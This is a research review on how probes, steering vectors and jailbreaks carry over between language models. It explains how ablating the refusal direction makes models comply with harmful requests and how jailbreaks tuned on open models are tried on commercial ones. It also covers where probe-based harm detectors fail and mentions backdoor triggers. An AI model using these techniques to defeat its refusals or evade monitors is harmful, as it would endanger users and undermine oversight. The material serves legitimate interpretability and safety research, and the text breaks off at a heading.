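# How probes, steering vectors and jailbreaks transfer between independently trained language models

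## Probes, steering vectors and jailbreaks, and what it means for them to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it further to act as a chat assistant and to refuse some requests. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these lists that correlate with concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. A *probe* is a tool for reading such a pattern, and a *steering vector* is used to change it, which often changes what the model writes. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, and it requires no access to the numbers.

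Researchers normally find or make a probe, steering vector or jailbreak in one model, the *source model*. It *transfers* if it also works in a separately trained *target model*. Transfer matters in practice because a probe that transfers saves the work of labelling data and building a new one, and because an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a freely downloadable model and try it on a commercial one. Transfer is also evidence about the models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) that a finding about one model's internals has no bearing on any other when researchers rebuild every tool from scratch for every model.

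### Hidden states and directions

A model starts by giving each token a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. The lists then pass through a series of layers. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the token's list, number by number. After any layer, a token's list is therefore the sum of its starting numbers and everything the layers so far have added. This sum is called the *hidden state*, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

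A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and an arrow in that space is a *direction*. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, so that moving a hidden state along one of them means more honesty, say, or a more favourable opinion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts correspond approximately to directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all do. Probes and steering vectors need only the weak version. In real models, the directions for different concepts are rarely at exact right angles, so changing one concept can also change others. Directions also drift between layers and between languages.

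### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction *w* used as a probe scores each hidden state *h* by the dot product *w·h*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A high score means that the hidden state lies far along the direction. Researchers judge a probe by scoring examples with and without the concept and computing the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This equals the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. For example, if three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

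The simplest way to find a direction is to take the *mean difference*, which is the average hidden state on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The best-known example is the *refusal direction*, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions each. For each model, they computed the mean difference at every layer for each of the few formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply, then chose as the refusal direction the one that worked best on held-out instructions.

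They then added the vector to the hidden states at its own layer, which made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. A vector added to the hidden states this way is called a steering vector. They also removed the direction by subtracting, from every hidden state at every layer, the part that lies along it. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then began to comply. Addition shows that the direction is enough to produce refusal and removal shows that refusal depends on it, so the two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone.

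The recipe also works for many concepts besides refusal. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write 1,000 short stories for each side of 1,036 opposed pairs of concepts, such as honesty and deception, and took the mean differences in six models from three families. In every family, each direction picked out at least one real example of its concept in chat logs or web text, and adding the directions pushed the models' answers toward the intended side for almost every pair. With only eight stories per side, a direction already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. Yet two directions built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from two halves of the full set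 had a similarity of 0.994 or more. A small sample can therefore yield a good probe that points well away from the direction a larger sample would give, which can mislead comparisons between directions.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including requests for harmful material, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, with stronger steering producing more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing a direction showed clearer differences between the kinds of refusal. Without the safety direction,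 the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were vague or beyond their abilities. If two clearly different directions in one model can produce nearly the same refusal rates, then a direction transferred from another model can match the effect of the target's own direction without being the same direction. From here on, "the refusal direction" means the one that Arditi and colleagues defined, harmful minus harmless.

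The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best direction for changing it. The mean difference ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter, and a probe usually improves when it gives less weight to the dimensions where they scatter most. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a continuous range of directions in three models, from a probe adjusted in this way to the plain mean difference. It held the disturbance to unrelated text constant so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So a direction that can read a concept in a second model can't necessarily change it there.

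### Jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, and others translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. An *adversarial suffix* is a string that works as a jailbreak when added after the request, and a search program finds it by trial and improvement. All of these jailbreaks are text, so they can be tested on another model without conversion, by entering the same prompt and checking whether the model refuses.

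The transfer of a jailbreak is easy to test but hard to interpret. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction as it spreads from the request to the tokens where the reply begins, which gives some reason to connect jailbreaks with internal directions. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) builds on the broader hypothesis that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input, so models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same prompts. But two models can be vulnerable to the same prompt for other reasons. For example, their safety training may have left out the same kind of request. The shared weakness would then come from the training data and need not involve a common direction.

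### How much of an effect survives the move

For probes and steering vectors the researcher must first convert the direction, usually with a *map*, a function fitted to turn one model's hidden states into another's. The converted arrow is the *carried direction*. To judge it one needs the *native direction*, which is the one found in the target model itself, and a measurement of the target with no intervention. Armstrong and colleagues combine them in a ratio called *recovery*:

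recovery = (carried effect − no-intervention effect) / (native effect − no-intervention effect)

Suppose a model refuses 0% of a set of harmless requests without steering, 80% when steered with its native refusal direction, and 60% when steered with a direction carried over from another model. Recovery is (60 − 0)/(80 − 0), or 75%. If the model had already refused 20% without steering, the same two results would give (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or about 67%, because steering would not account for all of the 60%. Values above 100% mean that the carried direction increased refusals more than the native one did. Negative values mean that it reduced refusals below the unsteered rate.

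For probes, Sadeghi and Becker subtract 0.5 from both AUROCs before dividing, because a useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. If a carried probe has an AUROC of 0.8 and a native one has 0.9, the carried probe keeps 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the native probe's advantage over guessing.

The ratio can mislead in two ways. First, when the native direction has almost no effect, the denominator is close to zero, and tiny differences produce huge or meaningless percentages. Armstrong and colleagues therefore leave out targets whose own tool fails, and report their sentiment probe as plain accuracy. Second, a strong enough push in any direction may disrupt a model and change its answers. To check for this, they run *control directions* of equal size: a random direction, a random direction at right angles to the native one, and a random direction from the source model sent through the same map. In the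 example above, a recovery of 75% would be weak evidence of transfer if a random direction reached 70%.

### Degrees of independence

Transfer between two copies of one model would be trivial, so its value as evidence depends on how independently the two models were developed. The least independent pairs worth testing share a design and a training corpus and differ only in the *seed*, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Models of different sizes in one family are more independent, but they usually share most of their data and much of their development. Distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate another's output, can also link two models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists the smaller Gemma 3 models as distilled. Developers can also distill another company's model, so a model with its own design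 and starting weights may still have been trained to imitate another. Models that different developers trained from scratch are the most independent pairs available.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, that a new initial training run changes which jailbreaks work on a model much more than new data does. They compared 150 models of one billion parameters each. To make these, they trained on 25 corpora with three seeds per corpus, then gave each resulting model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers correlated, prompt by prompt, how often two models failed to refuse. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same initial training run, 0.811 for models with the same corpus but different seeds, and 0.779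 for models that differed in both. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware produced models barely more alike than two runs with different seeds.

The correlation of 0.779 still looks high for models that share neither a run nor a corpus. This is partly because nearly every model refuses the bluntest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks, which raises the correlation regardless of how similar the models are internally. When Chang and colleagues removed the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request, on the subset of prompts that allowed it, the gap between same-run and different-run pairs widened from 0.210 to 0.525. All 150 models also had the same architecture and, in the main experiment, the same safety data, so the comparison doesn't establish how closely results would match for models from two rival companies.

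Preferences passed on through training data follow a similar pattern. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers alone. When teacher and student began as the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students named the animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group did. The share was 47% for models with the same starting weights but a different data order, 19% when both differed, and 14% between Pythia and OLMo, a family with another architecture. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain also fell, from 35 percentage points within one model to 2.5 across the two architectures. Most of the decline came as soon as teacher and student were no longer the same model, but some of the preference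 transferred in every pairing tested.

Separate companies also build on the same data and on each other's models. Hong and colleagues traced the published ancestry of 15 model families and repeatedly found the same sources, including Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl and text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. They also report that Anthropic found Claude 4 repeating fabrications from Claude 3, whose output had accidentally entered Claude 4's training data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the dependencies of four open models through their documentation and found that 75 to 82% of those they could verify led outside the developer's own organisation. Developers had repeatedly used Qwen, Llama, GPT-4 and DeepSeek to write, filter or judge training data. These counts cover only what developers disclose, so the real overlap is probably larger.

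AI-generated text on the open web also adds to this overlap. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Newer models learn from those pages, so even competitors' models are only partly independent. This makes it harder to say why models behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also found that the errors of more accurate models were highly correlated, even across developers and architectures. Capable models may tend to develop similar internal representations whatever their origin, or they may have learned the same mistakes from the same text. Both explanations are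 also possible when a direction transfers between two companies' models.

### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also compare two models without choosing any concept. One method is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for neural networks. Researchers run both models on the same inputs and make a table for each model of the similarity between every pair of hidden states. The two tables are the same size even if the models' hidden states have different lengths. Researchers then centre each table, to remove the effect of the average hidden state, and measure how closely the tables match. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the similarities among inputs follow the same pattern in both models, up to overall scale.

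*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is a less strict measure. For each input, researchers list the few other inputs whose hidden states are closest to it in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. If each list has five neighbours and three are shared, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Some researchers, including Angell and colleagues, instead divide by the number of different inputs across both lists, which is called "intersection over union". In this example there are 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different inputs, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same version. They also depend on the number of inputs tested. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) puts the share expected by chance at the number of neighbours divided by the number of inputs, which is roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs and 0.00001 for ten among a million. A score of 0.2 can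 therefore be far above chance even though most of the neighbours differ.

The choice between CKA and nearest neighbours affects the conclusion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that models converge as they become more capable, turned to nearest neighbours after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain how both results can be right. If one model stretches the larger distances between inputs but keeps their order, every input keeps the same neighbours, so the two models pass this looser test even though CKA can drop.

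Neither score involves a particular concept or direction. Rotating a model's entire space changes neither score, so even a perfect 1 doesn't show where to find the refusal direction in the target model, or whether adding it would have any effect. Transferring a direction between models tests this more directly, but a probe may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and a steering vector may work through a different mechanism from the target's own vector. Jailbreak transfer tests only behaviour, so whether the models share a usable internal direction has to be inferred.

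## Why a direction cannot be copied unchanged from one model to another

By 2023, researchers had used freely downloadable chat models to find adversarial suffixes that also worked on commercial ones. A decade of research had also shown that a slightly altered picture that fools one image classifier often fools others. Both results suggested that a picture that jailbreaks one *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and replies in text, would jailbreak others too.

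Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They adjusted a picture until the model that received it answered harmful requests, then tried the same picture on other models. The picture always worked on the model it was fitted to but hardly ever on another. A picture fitted to eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group. Transfer was no more likely between models that shared a vision component or language model.

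Attack images transferred partially, and only between very closely related models. One test used four models with the same starting weights, three of which had received extra training data. An image fitted to the fourth model raised the share of harmful and useful answers in the other three from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% in the fourth. Transfer also faded as a single model continued training. An image fitted to a model after one pass through its data produced a score of about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

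Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for why image jailbreaks fail to transfer that also applies to probes and steering vectors. A change to a model's input can carry over to another model because both receive the same input, but a change to its hidden states usually can't, because the other model arranges its hidden states differently. Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier suspected that the cause was the number of adjustable values in a picture. They estimated that there are at most 10^100 possible 20-token suffixes but about 10^2,000,000 possible pictures, which leaves room for a solution that works only on the models it was fitted to. This can't be the whole explanation, because pictures that fool image classifiers also have many adjustable values and do transfer.

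### Same outputs, different hidden states

Their argument begins with a simple network, A, which turns an input *x* into a hidden state φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers. Its output is the dot product of that list with a fixed list of weights *w*:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

Network B has the same hidden states multiplied by Q⁻¹, the inverse of some matrix Q. To compensate, its output weights are Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged. The two changes cancel:

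(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x)

B therefore gives exactly the same output as A for every input, including inputs altered by an attacker. Such an alteration changes both outputs by the same amount, and no test of behaviour could distinguish the two networks.

Now add a vector δ to the hidden state instead. The outputs become:

network A: w·(φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

network B: (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w·Qδ

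The effects are equal only if w·Qδ happens to equal w·δ, and an arbitrary Q gives no reason to expect that.

Suppose model A has the hidden state (3, 1) and the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. Model B has the same numbers in the opposite order, with hidden state (1, 3) and weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (2, 0) to A's hidden state raises its output to 5, but adding it to B's gives (3, 3) and leaves the output at 3. Getting the same effect in B requires adding (0, 2). A copied probe fails in the same way, since the direction (1, 0) gives a score of 3 in A and 1 in B.

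Model B has an exact equivalent of the direction that matters in model A, but at different coordinates. So when a direction copied from A fails in B, the failure alone is not evidence that the two models represent the concept differently in any way beyond their coordinates.

Training does little to make two models' coordinates agree. It rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce the same outputs from many arrangements of its hidden states, as long as its later weights match the arrangement. The random starting weights therefore help determine which arrangement a model ends up with. If two models have hidden states of different lengths, a direction from one can't be used in the other without conversion, because a list of 4,096 numbers can't be added to a list of 5,120.

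### How much survives by chance

Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much of an effect would survive if Q were a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a vector of fixed length, the strongest push on A's output is the one along *w*. Copying that vector into B produces this fraction of the original effect:

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of *w*, and θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version Qw. A random rotation is equally likely to turn *w* in any direction, so R behaves like one entry of a random list of *H* numbers whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, each square is 1/*H* on average. R is therefore positive half the time and negative half the time, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

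√(2/(πH))

For *H* = 4,096, the width of many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues also show that the chance of a fraction *t* or more surviving, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). At the same width, the chance of keeping 10% or more of the effect is below three in a billion.

The typical effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden state's width, so a model four times as wide would still keep about 0.6% of the effect. Their paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with width, but only the chance of strong transfer falls that fast. At either rate, a copied direction does no better here than a random control direction.

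The calculation shows that copying a direction can fail completely even when two networks differ only in their coordinates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models are not exact rotated copies of one another. Separately trained models also give different outputs, and most of their hidden states pass through many more layers of processing. Only experiments can show how closely trained networks resemble the ones in the calculation.

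### The same test in trained networks

Image classifiers allow the cleanest comparison because they take little enough compute to train many times. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard design, on the same small labelled pictures, changing only the random seed. All ten reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 pictures from one category and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them to a different, chosen category.

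Changes to the pixels fooled the other networks about as often as the source network, or slightly less. Changes to the hidden states still worked on the source but rarely on the others. Larger changes to the hidden states had more effect on the source but transferred no better, and fitting a change to as many as seven networks together didn't help. Only changes at layer 1, the earliest layer tested, occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there. Since the networks had the same design and data, a different seed alone was enough to make their hidden states incompatible.

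The language-model experiments used *soft prompts*. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers like those a model assigns to its tokens before the first layer, but researchers adjust the numbers freely, so the lists need not match any real token. Gupta and colleagues fitted soft prompts of 80 lists to eight language models, five times each, and then fed the same numbers to other models of equal width. One group contained an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, all with a width of 4,096. The soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful output in the other models. This evidence is weaker than the classifier result because the soft prompts varied widely in how well they worked even on the models they were fitted to, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

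Adversarial text transferred between some models where adversarial images had failed. Gupta and colleagues took 16 vision-language models from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, gave them no images, and fitted adversarial suffixes to two models at a time. On the other 14 models, a single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100%. Suffixes tended to work better on models with the same underlying language model as the source, while sharing a vision component made little difference. These results suggest that the images did not fail because the models were unusually resistant to jailbreaks.

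Gupta and colleagues fit the pictures into their account by treating them as changes to hidden states. In the models they studied, a *connector* converts the output of the vision component into numbers that the language model can process. Each model has its own connector, so two language models can receive quite different numbers for the same picture. One objection is that a picture is an input, and according to the proof, changes to inputs transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function. If pictures fail to transfer, the models must respond to them differently, and calling the pictures hidden-state changes after the fact doesn't explain why.

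Their measurements give this reading some support. On 100 ordinary pictures, no two of the models they could compare had similar hidden states just after the connector. When the researchers fitted a change to those hidden states instead of to the picture, it worked on other models, which suggests that the connector was the obstacle. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models, so the earlier failures do not reflect a fixed property of pictures.

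### When the hidden states already line up

If soft prompts fail to transfer because the models' coordinates are incompatible, they should transfer between models whose coordinates agree. Gupta and colleagues produced such models by training one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on three different datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saving versions along the way. This gave 13 models with a common origin but different weights. Soft prompts transferred consistently between them, and many worked as well on the target model as on the source.

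A large number of adjustable values does not by itself prevent a soft prompt from transferring. A soft prompt of 80 lists of 4,096 numbers has 327,680 such values, far more than a text suffix has tokens, which could have explained the failures between unrelated models. But soft prompts for the related models also had a very large number of adjustable values and did transfer, so the relationship between the models clearly mattered.

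To check that the coordinates agreed, the researchers ran pairs of models on the same 100 passages of web text. They compared the two models' hidden states entry by entry, using cosine similarity, and averaged the results across passages. Any two of the 13 related models scored above 0.9, while independently developed models scored below 0.05. CKA, which ignores rotations, separated the groups much less clearly, with scores above 0.99 for the related models and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent ones.

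Some independently trained models thus had nearly the same pattern of similarities among inputs but almost unrelated coordinates, as rotated copies would. The high CKA scores call for some caution, though, because the formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the centring step. Without centring, two models can score highly just because the hidden states within each model share a large common component.

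### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

Developers routinely train chat assistants and other models from a single *base model*, which has had only its initial training on text, so the hidden states of these models start out aligned. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works without correction after this further training.

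The study used four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model. Tsatsos trained each probe on a collection of 450 prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. One asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and its harmful counterpart asks how to kill a person. The tests used only types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data.

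On the base models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. When the same probes were applied unchanged to the successors, their AUROCs changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the first collection of prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second collection from other sources. The successors had become slightly easier to probe, so a probe trained on the successor itself usually did somewhat better than the copied one. On the first collection, the copied probes kept between 92 and 98% of the native probes' advantage over guessing.

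Tsatsos computed the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts in every model. This direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the DeepSeek versions and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the DeepSeek versions, these turned by comparable amounts, so the change there was not specific to safety.

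Turning a probe's direction by 30 degrees only slightly reduces its performance. If the two classes form equal, round, bell-shaped clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, and a probe that far off would have an AUROC within about 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

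The probes on the DeepSeek versions did better still. Based on their angles, they were expected to keep 82 to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88 to 98%, possibly because the direction turned partly toward dimensions in which the prompts hardly vary. A probe's score depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe, so it misses little when the direction turns toward those dimensions. Tsatsos presents this as exploratory, since it rests on four model families.

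A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, however, because an alarm also needs a cut-off. At their default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests in the second collection when run on the base models, and 38 to 68% when run on the DeepSeek versions. The probes may also have relied partly on alarming wording. They beat a classifier that used only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on the first collection, but the lead fell to as little as 0.03 on the second. Tsatsos tested only reading, so the results don't show whether a steering vector would still work after the same change in direction.

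How much further training changes a model's hidden states depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared each model's hidden state for a prompt with its base model's. For versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9998, so a probe trained on the base model would face almost no change. For the DeepSeek versions it ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, still far above the 0.05 or less that Gupta and colleagues measured between independent models.

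A tool can fail to transfer even between models that share a base. In a study that Tsatsos cites, Kissane and colleagues extracted a large set of directions from a base model and used it to reconstruct the hidden states of its chat version. For Mistral 7B, the reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, almost the same as with a set made for the chat model itself. For one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base model's set worked poorly. In another study that Tsatsos cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that detected the trigger transferred between models with different hidden goals and the same base, but not between models with different bases.

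### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A common base model also matters when nobody transfers a direction on purpose. The number sequences that passed an animal preference from a teacher model to a student are an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

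Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explained subliminal learning with steering vectors. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it write number sequences. They computed a *teacher vector*, the average change that the instruction makes to the model's hidden states. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the numbers and computed a *student vector*, the average difference between the trained copy's hidden states and the original's. The student vector pointed in much the same direction as the teacher vector. When the numbers came from a teacher with no special instruction, the similarity was only about 0.1.

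They then tested whether these vectors cause the effect:

- They removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, leaving the instruction in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
- They dropped the instruction and steered the model with the teacher vector instead. Students trained on its numbers did acquire the preference.
- They added the student vector to the original model, which raised its preference for the animal without any training.
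- They reset the trained student's hidden states along the student vector to their original values, which removed more than half of the preference.

The vector therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. Blank and colleagues explain that adding a vector for "loves cats" to a model makes it write more favourably about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The change in the numbers is unrelated to the meaning of cats and depends on how that particular model is built. Filtering the data removes anything about cats but leaves the change in the numbers. A student that is a copy of the teacher can reproduce those numbers more accurately by shifting its own hidden states along the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

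Blank and colleagues tested part of this directly. They added the teacher vector to the original model without giving it any instruction, and the model became better at predicting the teacher's number sequences. The improvement was about a third as large as the one from the real instruction.

In a separately trained model, a vector for "loves cats" would affect different numbers, or affect the same ones differently, so training on the teacher's data would not push the student along its own cat vector. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered one model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted text written by another model with the same trait. Between Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which come from different developers, steering generally did not improve prediction, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Between two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one for chat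 and one for reasoning, the vectors improved prediction in every combination, though they helped less with numbers written by the other version.

Training students on the numbers gave similar results. None of three animal preferences clearly passed between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. The largest increase was from 11.9 to 13.2% of answers, and several preferences fell. When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0 to 67.7%. With the same teacher and students of four other Qwen2.5 sizes, that share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Belonging to the same family was therefore not enough for the preference to pass. Models of different sizes have hidden states of different shapes and learn them separately.

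Evidence that subliminal learning may depend on LoRA complicates this account. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA, and found that students copied steering vectors more weakly without it. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA is not strictly necessary, although it may matter more in larger models.

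Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different starting weights, which rules out the strict claim that teacher and student must be the same model. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, the median gain was only 0.8 percentage points, even among the students that beat every control. Tang and colleagues also question one argument for the steering account. Blank and colleagues had found that traits pass on more readily when their vectors steer the model well. Tang and colleagues found the same association, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

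The difference between related and unrelated models nearly vanished when Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, instead of copying the teacher's numbers. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In the main comparison, students with the same origin as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

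This appears to be partly because the probabilities include the names of animals. In a version of the experiment limited to the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues excluded those names from what the student learned. The preference then transferred much more weakly, even between copies of one model, and almost none of it transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. The token for "bear" means the same thing in both models however their hidden states are arranged, so a preference carried by that token's probability can transfer without shared coordinates.

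## Maps that connect the hidden states of two models

Two separately trained models arrange their hidden states differently, but researchers can learn a map from one model's hidden states to the other's by running both models on the same passages, which need no labels. They record each model's hidden states at a chosen layer, pair the states that come from the same input, and fit a regression to predict one from the other.

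Researchers who map one model's hidden states to another's first have to decide which tokens to pair, because models from different families often split text differently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end after it. Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem by recording only the hidden state at the last token of each text.

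Researchers must also choose which layers to pair. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) pairs layers at a similar relative depth. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) takes a layer in the smaller model and pairs it with the layer in the larger model that correlates with it best.

### Ridge regression and rotation

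The usual map is a matrix M plus a constant list of numbers b, which turns a hidden state of model A into a prediction of model B's. *Ridge regression* chooses them by minimising

Σ ‖h_B(x) − M·h_A(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over the texts x. The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second penalizes the squared entries of M. The penalty matters because M has enough entries to fit chance patterns in the sample, about 17 million when both models have a width of 4,096. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts and chose the penalty's strength, α, by testing on 3,200 others.

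A ridge map can rotate the space, stretch some directions, shrink or discard others, and connect models of different widths. It can't express a curved relationship, such as an entry in B's hidden state that equals the product of two entries in A's. It also can't supply information that A's hidden state lacks, so where A is uninformative, the best prediction is B's average. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models predicted 48 to 70% of the variance in the target model's hidden states on new neutral text.

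A *rotation* is a stricter map. Researchers first subtract each model's average hidden state, then find the matrix Q that minimises the squared error while preserving all lengths and angles. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Multiplying the paired hidden states together and summing over texts gives a matrix C. The singular value decomposition writes C as U·S·Vᵀ, a rotation followed by a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives

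Q = U·Vᵀ

Q may include a reflection. If the two models have different widths, Q can preserve lengths exactly only when it maps from the narrower model to the wider one.

A rotation can't correct for a model that stretches one direction more than another, so it often fits worse than a ridge map. But it also can't improve the fit by shrinking the parts of A that disagree with B, so a close fit is stronger evidence that the two models arrange inputs similarly.

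*Relative representations* make the hidden states of two models comparable without fitting a map between them. Researchers choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and replace each hidden state with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' hidden states in the same model. Suppose model B's hidden states are model A's with the two coordinates swapped, so that (3, 1) in A becomes (1, 3) in B. Two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A are then at (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. The similarities are about 0.95 and 0.32 in both models, so a probe trained on A's lists also works on B's.

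Like a rotation, this method fails when one model stretches some directions more than others. If B instead doubled A's first number, the similarities in B would be about 0.99 and 0.16. Steering is also harder, because researchers would first have to convert the list of similarities back into a hidden state that the model's later layers can process.

### Steering vectors and probes need different maps

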